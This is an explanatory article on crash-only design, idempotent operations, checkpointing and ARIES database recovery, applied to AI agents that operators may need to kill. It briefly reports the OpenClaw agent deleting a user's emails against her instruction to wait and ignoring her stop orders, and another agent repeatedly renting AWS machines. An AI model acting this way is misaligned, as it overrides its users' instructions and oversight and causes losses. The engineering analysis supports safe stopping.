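# Crash-only software, idempotent operations and checkpointing: designing programs and AI agents that can be killed at any moment

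## What does a hard kill leave behind?

Crash-only design, idempotent operations and checkpointing are techniques for writing software that leaves the world in an acceptable state no matter when an operator kills it. Crash-only software stops only by crashing and starts only by recovering. An idempotent operation has the same effect whether a program runs it once or several times. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a computation's state from which the computation can continue. Engineers developed these techniques in databases, operating systems and large web services, where machines fail often enough that builders have to plan for it.

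They now matter for AI agents too. An agent is a program in which a language model picks actions, such as sending email, changing files or paying for things, and ordinary code carries them out. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders stock from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve a price and then three weeks for the goods. During that time, the agent's process may restart, calls to suppliers may fail, and messages may arrive late, twice or never. People also sometimes need to stop an agent quickly.

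### Memory and durable state

A process is a running program. The operating system gives each process its own memory and keeps track of the files and network connections it has open. The contents of memory vanish when the process ends. The process's durable state is whatever it has written to a disk or sent to a database, and this survives. For example, when a word processor is killed, the saved file remains but an unsaved paragraph is lost.

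In an agent, the program around the language model (the agent harness) calls the model, runs its tools and keeps the history. If the harness keeps that history only in memory, it is lost when the process is killed. Such losses are common. In *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026) read the code and configuration of 433 open-source agent systems that ship as containers (packaged programs that a platform such as Docker can start, stop and replace). Of the 265 systems that needed to keep conversations, paused runs or memories between requests, 99 would lose them in an ordinary restart.

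### Asking a process to stop, and killing it

On Linux and similar systems, one process stops another by sending it a signal. SIGTERM is a request to stop, which the receiving program can catch or ignore. If it catches the signal, it can finish or tidy up its work before exiting, which is a graceful shutdown. According to the Linux manual's *signal(7)* page, a program cannot catch, block or ignore SIGKILL. The process is stopped without running any more of its own code, which is a hard kill. Power loss is also a hard kill, and it erases any data that the operating system had accepted from the program but not yet written to disk.

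Platforms usually send a request to stop before they kill a program. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, sends SIGTERM, waits 30 seconds by default and then sends SIGKILL to whatever is still running, according to its *Pod Lifecycle* documentation. Docker waits ten seconds by default, which is too short for some agents. The production server of LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, can take up to 180 seconds to finish running work after a SIGTERM. In all eight deployments where Mastouri and colleagues could compare the two limits, Docker's was still set to ten seconds. An operator who stops one of these servers during a long job expects a graceful shutdown, but Docker kills the server after ten seconds.

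Rented cloud machines can also be stopped without warning. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, rents out spare capacity as Spot Instances, which it can take back when it needs them. AWS's *Spot Instance interruption notices* describes a warning issued two minutes before AWS stops or terminates such a machine. But AWS's *Prepare for Spot Instance interruptions* states that the interruption may come before the warning, so a program can't rely on having those two minutes.

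Users can also ask an agent to stop by typing "stop" into the chat, which is a softer request than SIGTERM. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest what to delete from her inbox and to take no action until she told it to. It started deleting emails anyway. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she twice ordered it to stop, in different words, and then ran to the computer and killed the processes. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. A programmer decides in advance how code will handle SIGTERM, but a typed order usually goes to the model as more text, and what happens next depends on the model. Readers told Yue afterward that OpenClaw's code does recognize a plain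 "stop" message. Killing the processes worked, but it could only prevent further deletions.

### What outlives the process

The operating system does some of the cleanup. The POSIX Programmer's Manual, under *_Exit(3p)*, sets out what must happen on Unix-like systems when a process ends for any reason. The system closes the process's open files and releases its memory, but does not directly end its children, the other processes it started. A system process inherits them, and they can keep running. So if someone kills only an agent's harness, a long script the agent launched may well carry on.

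A hard kill can leave files half written. Programs commonly collect output in memory and write it out in batches, so a kill loses any batch not yet written. The file may then end in the middle of a line.

A hard kill can leave locks in place. A lock is a marker that reserves something for one program at a time, such as an entry in a shared database that reads "billing run in progress". On a single machine, the operating system can release some of the locks a dead process held. According to the POSIX Programmer's Manual, the system reverses a dead process's changes to a semaphore, one kind of lock, only if the process registered them for reversal beforehand. The operating system can't release a lock held on another machine. *Graceful shutdown of pods with Kubernetes* lists releasing these distributed locks among the reasons to shut down gracefully, and a hard kill skips that step. Unless the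 lock expires by itself, the next run keeps waiting for the dead process to release it.

A process cannot cancel a request simply by dying after sending it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study of how agents handle failed requests, gives three possible explanations for a missing answer. The service may never have carried out the request, it may have carried it out but the reply was lost, or the request may still be on its way and take effect after the sender has moved on. The sender cannot tell these cases apart, so the request has an unknown outcome. In one of Li's tests with simulated services, a request that seems to have failed takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, whatever the agent does in the meantime. A process killed right after sending a request is worse off than one that waited and got no answer, because it cannot receive a reply even if one arrives.

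Finally, rented machines keep running and costing money. Mastouri and colleagues found 22 systems that create sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) or other resources that someone pays for. In 14 of them, the code that releases these resources either doesn't exist or runs only during shutdown, which a hard kill skips. In a May 2026 incident, according to InfoQ (2026), an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning a hobbyist network. The agent rented five large machines and then repeatedly applied its setup template, which duplicated the whole arrangement. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30 (later reduced to $1,894). Nobody had killed this agent, but killing it would not have stopped the charges, since the machines did not need the agent to run.

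### An agent that charges three customers

Suppose a company tells an agent to charge three customers, record each charge in the company's database, and then email a summary to the finance team. The agent charges customer A through a payment provider and records the charge, does the same for B and then C, and sends the email. Li gives agents almost the same task, billing two or three customers for an invoice and then notifying finance.

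The agent can be killed at two points between B's charge and B's record. At the first, the payment company has taken B's money, but its reply hasn't reached the agent. At the second, the reply has arrived, but the agent hasn't yet written the record. The table compares these with a kill before the agent requests B's charge.

| Moment of the kill | Who has paid | What the agent had in memory | What the database lists |
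|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request to charge B | A | A paid | A |
| After B's charge, before the reply | A and B | A paid, B unknown | A |
| Just before B's record | A and B | A and B paid | A |

The last column is the same in every row, and it is the only one of the three that a restarted agent can read from its own records. If the agent finds A in the database, it may conclude that B comes next. That is correct after the earliest kill, but after either of the later two, running B makes the payment a second time. Before the last kill, the agent had the correct answer, but only in memory.

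The restarted agent could ask the payment company for a list of recent charges, if the company offers one. That settles both of the later cases, but it does not help when B's charge is still on its way. The list comes back without that charge, so the agent charges B again, and then the first charge goes through as well. An idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment company recognize a repeated request, prevents this double charge. A refund does not fully undo it. In grading his tests, Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even when the agent has refunded it, because the customer was still charged.

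### At most once, at least once, exactly once

If the agent wrote each record before making the charge, a kill between the two steps would leave a database that lists B as charged when B has paid nothing, and the restarted agent would move on to C. Confluent's *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees* describes the same choice for programs that read messages from Kafka, a system for passing streams of data between programs. A program that saves its place in the stream before processing a message will skip that message if it crashes between the two steps, while one that saves its place afterward will repeat the message.

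At-most-once means that an action happens once or not at all. The agent that records first and charges second works this way, and if it is killed between the two steps, the company loses a payment.

At-least-once means that an action is never skipped but may happen more than once. The agent works this way when it charges first, records the charge second, and repeats any unrecorded charge after a restart. If it is killed after charging B but before recording the charge, it will charge B again when it restarts.

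Exactly-once means that every action takes effect once and only once, even if something crashes. This is literally impossible when failures can occur, according to a textbook chapter from Manning, but combining at-least-once delivery with an idempotent step gives the same result.

Confluent warns that many systems claim exactly-once delivery without accounting for failures outside their own boundary. Kafka can offer it when data moves from one Kafka stream to another, because it saves a program's output and its place in the stream together, so that both take effect or neither does. The billing agent doesn't have this guarantee by default, because the charge happens at the payment company, the record is in the database of the company using the agent, and nothing ensures that both are updated together.

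### Three demands on a killed task

"Safe to kill" can mean three different things. A task is safe to abandon if its effects so far are acceptable even if nothing ever runs again. It is safe to resume if it can reach the correct result after a restart without repeating or losing anything. A system stays stopped if, once ordered to stop, it does not run again until an authorized person restarts it.

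Suppose the billing agent is killed after charging B but before recording the charge. The task is safe to abandon if the company treats the payment company's ledger as its real accounts and its own database as a convenience copy, and can accept billing C late or never. A and B have paid what they owed, and the missing record does no harm. But the task is not safe to resume, because a restarted agent would rely on the company's database and charge B again.

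Suppose instead that the payment company recognizes repeated requests. A restarted agent can then request B's charge again without charging B twice, write the record and go on to C, so the task is safe to resume. But if the company also cuts off every customer with no recorded payment at midnight, the task is not safe to abandon, because B will lose service despite having paid unless the agent restarts before then.

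Neither arrangement determines whether the agent stays stopped. Suppose the operator killed it because the prices were wrong and every customer was paying ten times too much. Many systems run under a supervisor, a program that restarts other programs when they die. The supervisor starts a new process, which resumes the task without a single duplicate and overcharges C. The better the agent is at resuming, the more reliably it continues the overcharging that the operator meant to stop. If the operator instead switches off the only machine that can run the agent, the agent stays stopped, but this alone repairs nothing. B's record is still missing, midnight is still approaching, and a later restart will still charge B twice if the payment company does not recognize repeated requests.

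Whether a Docker container restarts after a SIGKILL depends partly on how the signal was sent. Docker's kill command sends SIGKILL by default, but Docker treats this as a stop ordered by the user and leaves the container down. To imitate a crash, Mastouri and colleagues had to send SIGKILL directly to the server process, because Docker applies its restart policy only in that case. This policy is the setting that determines whether a crashed container starts again.

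## Why build software that can only stop by crashing?

Crash-only software has no graceful shutdown. George Candea and Armando Fox, then at Stanford University, proposed the design in *Crash-Only Software* (2003) and summed it up in two equations, stop=crash and start=recover. They had in mind large internet services, which consist of many separate components and handle huge numbers of short requests.

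### The argument against a clean shutdown

"Crash-Only Software" argues that because nobody can rule out crashes, every program needs recovery code that works, whether or not it also has a shutdown routine. Even telephone exchanges and mainframes crash. If the recovery code can protect the data after a crash, it can also do so after an ordinary stop. The shutdown routine then adds no safety, but programmers still have to write and maintain it, and it can introduce bugs.

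The usual reason for keeping a shutdown routine is speed. Many Unix file systems keep recent changes to their bookkeeping, such as which parts of the disk belong to which file, in memory for a while because writing each change to disk immediately would be slow. A clean shutdown writes these changes to disk, but a crash loses them, and a repair program then has to search the disk for inconsistencies, which takes a long time and does not always succeed. Candea and Fox consider this tradeoff fine for a system that has to be fast but bad for one that has to be available.

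A clean shutdown can also take longer overall. Candea and Fox timed three systems, restarting each one cleanly and then by crashing it:

| System | Clean reboot | Crash reboot |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat 8 Linux (ext3 file system) | 104 seconds | 75 seconds |
| JBoss 3.0 application server | 47 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Windows XP | 61 seconds | 48 seconds |

The clean times include both shutting down and starting up. Crashing cut the total time by 17% to 28%, and neither method lost important data. Candea and Fox call the comparison casual, and their choice of systems shortened the crash times. The Linux machine used ext3, which logs its changes to recover quickly. With an older file system, repair after a crash could have taken far longer than a shutdown.

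Recovery code is also hard to get right, because in most programs it runs rarely and under conditions that developers struggle to reproduce. A crash-only program runs it at every start, so bugs in the recovery code have many more chances to show up before a serious outage. Routine restarts mostly exercise the easy cases, though, so testers still have to create the difficult ones on purpose.

Crashing also gives a system one response to many kinds of fault. If a component hangs, returns nonsense or runs out of memory, something outside it kills and restarts it. The components around it need to handle only one kind of failure, in which a component is briefly unavailable while it restarts.

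### Why a restart often works

All this assumes that the fault will not recur as soon as the program restarts. Jim Gray, who worked at Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, made the classic case for that assumption in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985). He divided software bugs into Bohrbugs, which occur every time the program repeats the same operation, and Heisenbugs, which usually vanish on a second try because they depend on something like timing or a momentary shortage of storage. He reasoned that testing finds most Bohrbugs, so the bugs left in mature software are mainly Heisenbugs.

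Gray checked this against the error logs of one Tandem program, the spooler, on several dozen systems. When a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and a partner process retried the operation. Of 132 software faults, only one also stopped the partner. Gray also wanted software modules to be "fail-fast", meaning they either work correctly or detect their own fault and stop.

*Crash-Only Software and Microreboot* (Candea, 2005) recounts that shortly after NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft landed, one of its processes failed to finish on time, and the control software restarted everything on board. The spacecraft went back to work before engineers found the cause, a deadlock that was hard to reproduce (a "Heisenbug").

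The programming language Erlang takes a similar approach. Armstrong (2003), in *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors*, pointed out that running several copies of a program protects against faulty hardware but not faulty software, since every copy has the same fault. (Gray's partner process helped because it retried the operation later, under slightly different conditions. Two processes running in lockstep would both have failed.) Erlang processes share no memory and interact only through messages, so one can die without damaging the others. Armstrong's rule in *Erlang A Language For Programming Reliable Systems* is that a process should do its job or fail as soon as possible, and that other processes should be able to detect the failure and the reason for it. Programmers call this "let it crash", and Verraes (2014) used *Let It Crash* as the title for a selection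 of passages from Armstrong's textbook.

Crash-only software itself grew out of recovery-oriented computing, a joint project of Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. Brown and Patterson (2001), in *Embracing Failure*, argued that failures of hardware, software and people are inevitable and that builders should concentrate on recovery and repair. Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, described the goal as shortening the time to repair a system instead of lengthening the time between its failures. The reasoning rests on the usual formula for availability, the share of time that a system is working:

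availability = time to failure / (time to failure + time to repair)

Both times are averages. Gray's typical large system of the 1980s failed about once every two weeks and took 90 minutes to recover, which gives an availability of 99.6%. Making failures ten times rarer would raise this to about 99.96%, and so would cutting recovery to nine minutes. Candea bet that faster recovery would be easier to achieve, because decades of work on preventing failures had reached diminishing returns.

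### An off switch that needs no cooperation

In Candea and Fox's design, the off switch for a component is outside it. Their examples, SIGKILL and cutting the power to a physical or virtual machine, run none of the component's own code. A shutdown routine inside the component is least dependable when operators most need it, since a program stuck in an infinite loop may never reach it. Candea explains that a reboot needs the cooperation only of the layer above, so the operating system can kill a process whatever that process is doing. When Summer Yue killed OpenClaw's processes, she depended only on the operating system, rather than on the agent to stop itself, as she had when she typed orders to it.

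The switch is also idempotent, so turning off a component that is already dead does no harm. When a component stops responding, a recovery manager (a program that decides what to restart) can therefore kill it without first checking whether it is dead, stuck or just slow, because it will be off afterwards in every case.

As with any hard kill, requests that the component has already sent may still take effect. The component also does not stay off, because the recovery manager in a crash-only system normally restarts it within moments.

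### Five design rules

Killing components this freely is safe only if they follow certain rules. Candea and Fox give five main ones.

Components must keep all important lasting data in dedicated stores, such as databases. A component crash then can't destroy the only copy, and the component has little to repair when it restarts. This also moves the difficult work from application programmers to the specialists who write databases. The stores have to be crash-only too, or the problem just moves from the component to the store. Many databases can survive a crash without losing data but take a long time to recover. An exception was the original design of the Postgres database, which never overwrote old data. After a crash it only had to mark unfinished transactions as aborted, so it recovered almost instantly, though it ran somewhat more slowly during normal operation.

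Something outside each component must enforce its boundaries, for example by running it as a separate process or in its own virtual machine. This prevents a faulty component from overwriting other components' memory. It also makes clear in advance exactly what killing a component will destroy.

Every call from one component to another must have a timeout, so that a dead component doesn't freeze all those waiting for it. When a call times out, the caller reports the unresponsive component to the recovery manager, which can kill and restart it. This works well inside one company's system, but an agent that gets no answer from a payment company can't restart that company's servers and doesn't know whether its request went through.

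Components must hold every resource on a lease, a right that lapses unless the holder renews it in time. This prevents a dead component from keeping locks, memory or storage forever. Candea and Fox's example is a free email account with a six-month lease that renews at each login. If the owner doesn't log in for six months, the provider can delete the data. Processor time can also be leased, with a watchdog program killing any computation that fails to renew. Candea and Fox allow no infinite leases or timeouts, and one policy sets the maximum for the whole application.

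Suppose the lock in the company's database that reads "billing run in progress" has a five-minute lease. If the billing agent dies, the next run waits five minutes at most. A shorter lease would cut the wait, but a healthy agent would have to renew more often and could lose the lock during a brief network problem. An expired lease also means only that the holder did not renew it. An agent that freezes for six minutes may then resume billing as if it still had the lock. Leases are safer for things the owner can take back by force. A cloud provider, for example, could switch off a rented machine when its lease ran out, even if the agent that rented it had died long before.

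In a crash-only system, every request must carry the information needed to process it, a time limit, and a label saying whether it is idempotent. The information lets a restarted component continue where the crashed one stopped. The time limit prevents endless retries, and the label keeps the system from blindly repeating an operation such as a payment. While a component restarts, the system tells callers how long to wait. They then resend the request if it is idempotent and still has time left. Otherwise, the failure passes up the chain of callers until a component can handle it or the user sees an error. For a request that is not idempotent, the system can undo the partial work, compensate for it, or accept the inconsistency that a retry may cause.

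Candea and Fox limited their claims to short tasks on systems in one data center under one administration. They also say that retries are correct only if most requests are idempotent. The billing agent from the previous section falls outside these limits, because the payment company is a separate organization and a charge is not idempotent unless that company makes it so.

### Restarting an auction site piece by piece

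In *Microreboot* (2004), Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested the design on an online auction site. They converted RUBiS, a research application from Rice University that imitates eBay, into a crash-only program called eBid. It ran on JBoss, an open-source server for Java applications. They added a command to JBoss that restarts one component, such as the code for placing a bid, while the rest of the site keeps working. They called this kind of restart a microreboot.

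A microreboot is safe because it separates recovering the process from recovering the data. eBid kept accounts, items and bids in a MySQL database, which undid any transaction that a microreboot interrupted. Session data, such as who had logged in and which item they had selected, went into one of two stores. FastS was inside the server process, so it was fast, but its data survived only microreboots. SSM ran on other machines, so its data also survived a restart of the whole server. With either store, a restarted component had no data to repair and could accept requests immediately.

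A test program simulated 500 people using the site at once, each pausing an average of seven seconds between clicks. When requests failed, a recovery manager restarted the component it had identified as the likely cause. If requests kept failing, it restarted the web front end, then the whole application, then the server process, and then the operating system. If none of these restarts worked, it called a human.

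The researchers then deliberately introduced 26 kinds of fault into the site, including deadlocks, infinite loops, memory leaks and program errors. Some faults corrupted data by replacing a value with nothing, with an impossible value, or with a plausible wrong one, such as another user's ID. In 19 of the 26 cases, restarting a component or the web front end got the site working again, or the fault cleared without a restart. But in four of those 19, someone might still have to correct wrong database entries by hand.

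Microreboots did not cure the other seven. Memory leaks outside the application required restarting the server process or the operating system. Flipped bits in the process's memory or the processor's registers required restarting the server process, as did wrong results from system calls. Damage inside MySQL required repairing its tables. SSM detected damage to its own data with a checksum and discarded the bad object, so no restart was necessary.

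Nobody had published a systematic survey of faults in such systems, so the researchers chose the faults for their experiment on the advice of engineers in industry. The engineers' experience suggests that the curable faults are the common ones, but the experiment did not measure how often each fault occurs.

It did measure recovery times, each averaged over ten trials under load:

| What restarts | Average recovery time |
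|---|---|
| One component | 0.41 to 0.60 seconds |
| A group of five linked components | 0.83 seconds |
| Web front end | 1.03 seconds |
| Whole auction application | 7.70 seconds |
| Server process | 19.08 seconds |

Candea and colleagues injected three faults ten minutes apart in each of two runs. The recovery manager restarted the server process in one run and microrebooted in the other. In total, 11,752 requests failed with full restarts and 233 with microreboots, a reduction of 98%. The researchers counted every step in placing a bid as failed if any one step failed.

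The microreboots did better partly because they were faster and kept the rest of the site working. The test also stored sessions in FastS, which widened the gap because each full restart logged everyone out and requests kept failing after the server was back. SSM would have prevented those later failures, but it raised the average response time from about 15 milliseconds to about 28. Candea and Fox had expected crash-only software to handle fewer requests per second, but here the number differed by less than 2%, which was within the margin of error.

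Less disruptive restarts also make false alarms more tolerable. A full restart caused 3,917 failed requests on average, and a microreboot caused 78. If a monitor triggers 49 unnecessary microreboots before a necessary one, all 50 together cause 3,900 failed requests, slightly fewer than a single full restart. Candea and colleagues therefore conclude that microreboots are preferable even when 98% of alarms are false. The calculation counts only failed requests, which is reasonable for a website where a user can retry a failed click, but not for a system where each kill risks charging a customer twice.

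### When a restart is not enough

Restarting a program does little about a bug that the same input triggers every time. One version of the Apache web server crashed whenever a browser sent it a very long address, and restarting it would not have prevented the next crash. An automatic retry makes this worse by resending the request that caused the crash.

Bugs that recur may be much more common than Gray's figures suggest. Of 139 serious bugs that users reported in Apache, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database in the 1990s, 113 recurred whenever a user repeated the same actions, and only 12 depended on passing conditions such as timing. These counts are of distinct bugs, not failures, and people may not report failures they can't reproduce. Gray looked at one mature program from a company that specialized in reliability. New code that changes every week probably has more bugs that recur.

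A restart can help even with some bugs that recur. A program with a memory leak will run out of memory every time, but each restart gives it another stretch of normal operation. Some large American financial companies restarted their Java servers daily for this reason. In a 30-minute test with artificial leaks, Candea and colleagues lost 1,383 requests when they restarted components whenever memory ran low, against 11,915 when they restarted the whole server process.

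Some bugs recur after a restart. When eBid's recovery manager detected the same failures recurring, it alerted a human. Rx, a more ambitious system built by Qin, Tucek and colleagues, returns a failed program to a recent checkpoint and reruns it in a modified environment, where a bug that would normally recur may not. Candea warns against using restarts as a substitute for fixing bugs. If a team tests less because restarts seem to fix everything, it will release more bugs that recur after a restart, and restarts will then resolve fewer of its failures.

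Corrupted durable state is harder to deal with, because a restart clears the memory but the program then reads the same bad data back in. Candea and colleagues want data stores that can repair their data or at least detect damage, as SSM did with its checksum. But a matching checksum shows only that the data has not changed since the program wrote it, so it can't detect that the program wrote the wrong user's ID. eBid needed manual repairs after faults of this kind.

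Saving more state can even make matters worse. *The Impact of Recovery Mechanisms on the Likelihood of Saving Corrupted State* (Chandra and Chen, 2002) distinguishes recovery systems designed for a particular application from generic ones, which take checkpoints or keep logs without using any knowledge of the program. A generic system has no way to detect corrupted data, so it may save it along with everything else. *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* (Lowell, Chandra and Chen) finds that recovering from such failures requires meeting another condition besides saving the program's work. Candea and colleagues say that generic checkpointing worked poorly on Unix because corrupted data survived. Crash-only design avoids part of the problem by discarding everything in a component's memory and keeping only what the component deliberately stored.

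Slow starts are another obstacle, since the design depends on quick recovery. Candea met this problem in Mercury, the control software for a satellite ground station. The component that translated commands for the radio crashed often, and it restarted slowly because it had to negotiate with the radio hardware each time. He split it in two. A simple, stable part kept the connection to the radio and took over 21 seconds to restart, but it rarely had to. The buggy translator could now restart in under six seconds. Without any bugs being fixed, the system recovered about four times as fast.

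Candea concedes that dividing a program into many small components requires more interfaces and may make it buggier, and that the design may not suit some tightly connected systems, such as controllers that respond to sensors in real time. In his experience with existing Java applications, the hardest jobs were separating the code that manages session data from the rest and making sure that persistent data changed only through transactions.

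Restarts can also cause overload. Gray observed that the heaviest load on a system comes just after a restart, when the work that piled up during the outage arrives at once. Retries add to the load, and a component that is still recovering may fail again. To prevent this, Candea and Fox give callers different waiting times so that they don't all retry together, and limit the number of retries. They also use a proxy in front of the site to hold new requests during a recovery for at most eight seconds, which is about as long as people will wait for a web page.

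When a server in a group restarts, it also pushes its work onto the others. Candea and colleagues doubled the usual load and made one server fail. With two servers, a full restart left 3,227 requests waiting longer than eight seconds, while a microreboot left three. With eight servers, the counts were nine and zero. Microreboots and spare capacity both help, but these tests restarted one server at a time, so they do not show what happens when a power failure takes down every server at once.

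The last objection is that a hard kill destroys work that was about to finish, and the evidence supports it. Candea and colleagues microrebooted four components of eBid in turn and counted the failed requests. The average losses for the four added up to 94 requests when callers did not retry, and 48 when they did. Most of the remaining losses were requests that had already reached the component when the restart began. When the researchers then stopped sending new requests to a component 0.2 seconds before killing it, so that it could finish some of its work, the losses fell to nine.

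This short drain differs from the clean shutdown that Candea and Fox argued against, because the server only stops the flow of new requests, and the kill follows on schedule whether or not the component has finished. If the component is stuck, the drain saves no work and delays the kill by a fifth of a second. A system can safely use such a drain as long as its data would also survive a kill without one.

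A brief drain doesn't help a task that runs for hours. Candea lists long operations as a limit of microreboots because a restart partway through can discard a lot of work. eBid's results depend on requests that finish in a fraction of a second, while the agent that orders stock may wait three weeks for a delivery. Saving a long task's state at intervals reduces the loss, but the saved copy may include corruption that a restart would otherwise have cleared.

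## How does a database recover from a crash in the middle of a write?

Crash-only design moves a program's important data into dedicated stores, so those stores have to survive a hard kill at any moment. Databases do this with transactions, which are groups of changes that must either all take effect or all be discarded, such as reducing what a customer owes and adding the payment to the company's total receipts. A transaction commits when it finishes and its changes become permanent. Haerder and Reuter write in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* (1983) that the goal of recovery is a database that contains the changes of every committed transaction and none from unfinished ones. They expected databases to crash several times a week and wanted recovery to take a few minutes at most.

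Databases keep their data on disk in blocks called pages. To change an entry, a database reads the page containing it into memory, changes the copy there and writes the page back later, because writing to disk after every change would be slow. After a crash, the pages on disk may therefore contain changes from unfinished transactions and lack changes from committed ones.

### The write-ahead rule

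To be able to repair these pages, the database keeps a write-ahead log, a file to which it adds a record of every change. The log contains enough information to make each change again (redo) and to reverse it (undo). Two rules govern the order in which things reach the disk:

- The write-ahead rule: the database saves the undo information for a change before it writes the changed page over the old one.
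- The commit rule: the database saves a transaction's redo information and its commit record before it reports the transaction as committed.

If a page on disk contains an unfinished transaction's change, the write-ahead rule guarantees that the log on disk shows how to reverse it. If a page lacks a committed change, the commit rule guarantees that the log shows how to redo it. If a change's log record never reached the disk, losing the change does no harm, because the changed page never reached the disk either and the database had not yet reported the transaction as committed.

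The rules fix only the order of writes. The database can therefore collect log records in memory and save many of them at once.

### Steal and no-force

A database also needs a policy on when to write changed pages to disk. Under a steal policy, it may write a page that contains changes from an unfinished transaction. Under a no-force policy, a transaction can commit before the pages it changed reach the disk. The policies determine what recovery has to do after a crash:

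| | Force: changed pages reach the disk before the commit | No-force: changed pages may reach the disk after the commit |
|---|---|---|
| No-steal: unfinished changes stay in memory | Neither undo nor redo | Redo |
| Steal: unfinished changes may reach the disk | Undo | Undo and redo |

A database can avoid both undo and redo only if all of a transaction's pages reach the disk in one indivisible step. Otherwise, a crash during the commit leaves some pages new and others old.

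Force also slows down ordinary work. If a thousand transactions in a row add to the company's total, the database has to write the page that holds the total a thousand times. With no-force, it saves a short log record for each change and may write the page only once.

No-steal requires enough memory to hold every page that an unfinished transaction has changed. Also, when many transactions can change different entries on the same page, a busy page may always contain an unfinished change, so the database can never write that page to disk. For these reasons, many databases use steal and no-force, even though recovery then needs both undo and redo.

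### How ARIES keeps track of changes

*ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a recovery method designed for this combination. IBM used the method, at least in part, in its DB2 database and several other systems. ARIES gives each log record a log sequence number (LSN) higher than that of every earlier record. When the database changes a page, it adds a record to the log and stamps the page with that record's LSN. A page stamped 6 therefore includes every logged change to that page up to and including record 6.

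The stamp makes redo repeatable. A log record may describe an operation that is not idempotent, such as "add $80", which would give the wrong total if applied twice. ARIES makes the change and updates the stamp only if the page's stamp is lower than the record's number, which means the page lacks the change. The data and the stamp are on the same page, so they reach the disk together, provided that the disk writes each page whole. After a crash during redo, the stamp therefore still shows whether the total on disk includes the change, and ARIES can safely run redo again.

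The longer a database ran without checkpoints, the more of the log it would have to read to recover, so, as Haerder and Reuter point out, a database that rarely crashed would take especially long to recover. The simplest solution is to stop all work occasionally and write every changed page to disk, but this would make users wait.

ARIES instead uses fuzzy checkpoints, which let work continue and don't require writing any data pages. A fuzzy checkpoint saves two lists in the log. One contains the transactions in progress, with the latest log record of each. The other contains the pages whose changes may not have reached the disk, with the earliest log record that recovery may need for each page. The database keeps writing changed pages to disk in the background.

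The database records a checkpoint's location in a fixed place on disk only after it has written the whole checkpoint to disk. If it crashes while taking a checkpoint, recovery uses the previous one.

### Three passes through the log

Suppose customer A owes $100, customer B owes $80, and the company has received nothing so far. Transaction T1 records A's payment and T2 records B's. The machine loses power when the log on disk contains these six records (the checkpoint is simplified to one record):

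| LSN | Transaction | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1 | Page 1: subtract $100 from A's balance |
| 2 | None | Checkpoint: T1 in progress, latest record 1; page 1 may lack changes from record 1 on |
| 3 | T2 | Page 2: subtract $80 from B's balance |
| 4 | T1 | Page 3: add $100 to total receipts |
| 5 | T1 | Commit |
| 6 | T2 | Page 3: add $80 to total receipts |

The database had written pages 2 and 3 to disk at various moments before the crash, but not page 1:

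| Page | Contents on disk | LSN on the page | Correct contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A owes $100 | 0 | A owes $0 |
| 2 | B owes $0 | 3 | B owes $80 |
| 3 | Total is $100 | 4 | Total is $100 |

The database must keep T1's changes because T1 committed, and undo T2's because T2 did not. Page 1 lacks a committed change because of the no-force policy, and page 2 contains an uncommitted change because of the steal policy.

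The analysis pass reads forward from the checkpoint at record 2 and updates its two lists. It finds that T1 committed and T2 did not. It adds pages 2 and 3 to the list of pages that may be out of date, starting from records 3 and 4 respectively. Redo has to start at record 1, before the checkpoint, because that is the earliest record that any page may need.

The redo pass reads forward from record 1 and compares each record's number with the number stamped on the page it changes. Page 1 is stamped 0, so ARIES subtracts $100 from A's balance again and changes the stamp to 1. Page 2 already includes record 3, and page 3 already includes record 4, so ARIES skips both records. But page 3 doesn't include record 6, so ARIES adds $80, which makes the total $180.

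ARIES needs this last step even though T2 never committed and its changes are about to be undone. A page has only one number, which is meaningful only if the page includes every change up to it. Suppose ARIES skipped record 6 and then redid a committed transaction's later change to another entry on page 3. The page's new number would wrongly indicate that record 6 was included, and undo would subtract $80 that the total didn't contain. ARIES avoids this by first restoring the database to its state at the moment of the crash, including unfinished work, which Mohan and colleagues call "repeating history".

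The undo pass works backward through T2's changes, subtracting $80 from the total and then adding $80 to B's balance. A owes nothing, B owes $80, and the total is $100, as they should be.

### A second crash during recovery

Undo changes pages too, so ARIES logs it. For every change it reverses, it adds a compensation log record, which describes the reversal and points to the next change that still needs undoing. In the example, the undo pass adds two:

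| LSN | Transaction | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | T2 | Page 3: subtract $80 from total receipts (reverses record 6); next to undo: record 3 |
| 8 | T2 | Page 2: add $80 to B's balance (reverses record 3); nothing left to undo |

Now suppose the power fails again after record 7 and the corrected page 3 have reached the disk, but before record 8 has. Page 3 contains a total of $100 and the number 7. A recovery program that started undoing T2 from the beginning would subtract another $80, leaving a total of $20.

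ARIES runs all three passes again. Analysis finds record 7, which shows that record 3 is the next change to undo. Redo restores T1's change to page 1 if that page still hasn't reached the disk. It skips records 4, 6 and 7, because page 3 already has the number 7. Undo then goes straight to record 3, adds $80 to B's balance, and writes record 8.

If page 3 had not reached the disk before the second crash, the copy on disk would still have the number 4. Redo would repeat records 6 and 7, adding $80 and subtracting it again, and the total would still be $100. If record 7 had not reached the disk, the write-ahead rule would have kept the corrected page off the disk too, so ARIES could safely undo record 6 from the start.

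ARIES never undoes a compensation log record, so each change gets at most one such record, however often recovery crashes. This also limits how much log space undo can need. IBM's database manager for the OS/2 operating system used that limit to reserve enough log space to undo every transaction in progress. Among earlier systems without this protection, IBM's IMS could undo the same change several times, and DB2 could also undo its own undos. Mohan and colleagues report that this caused severe problems for customers.

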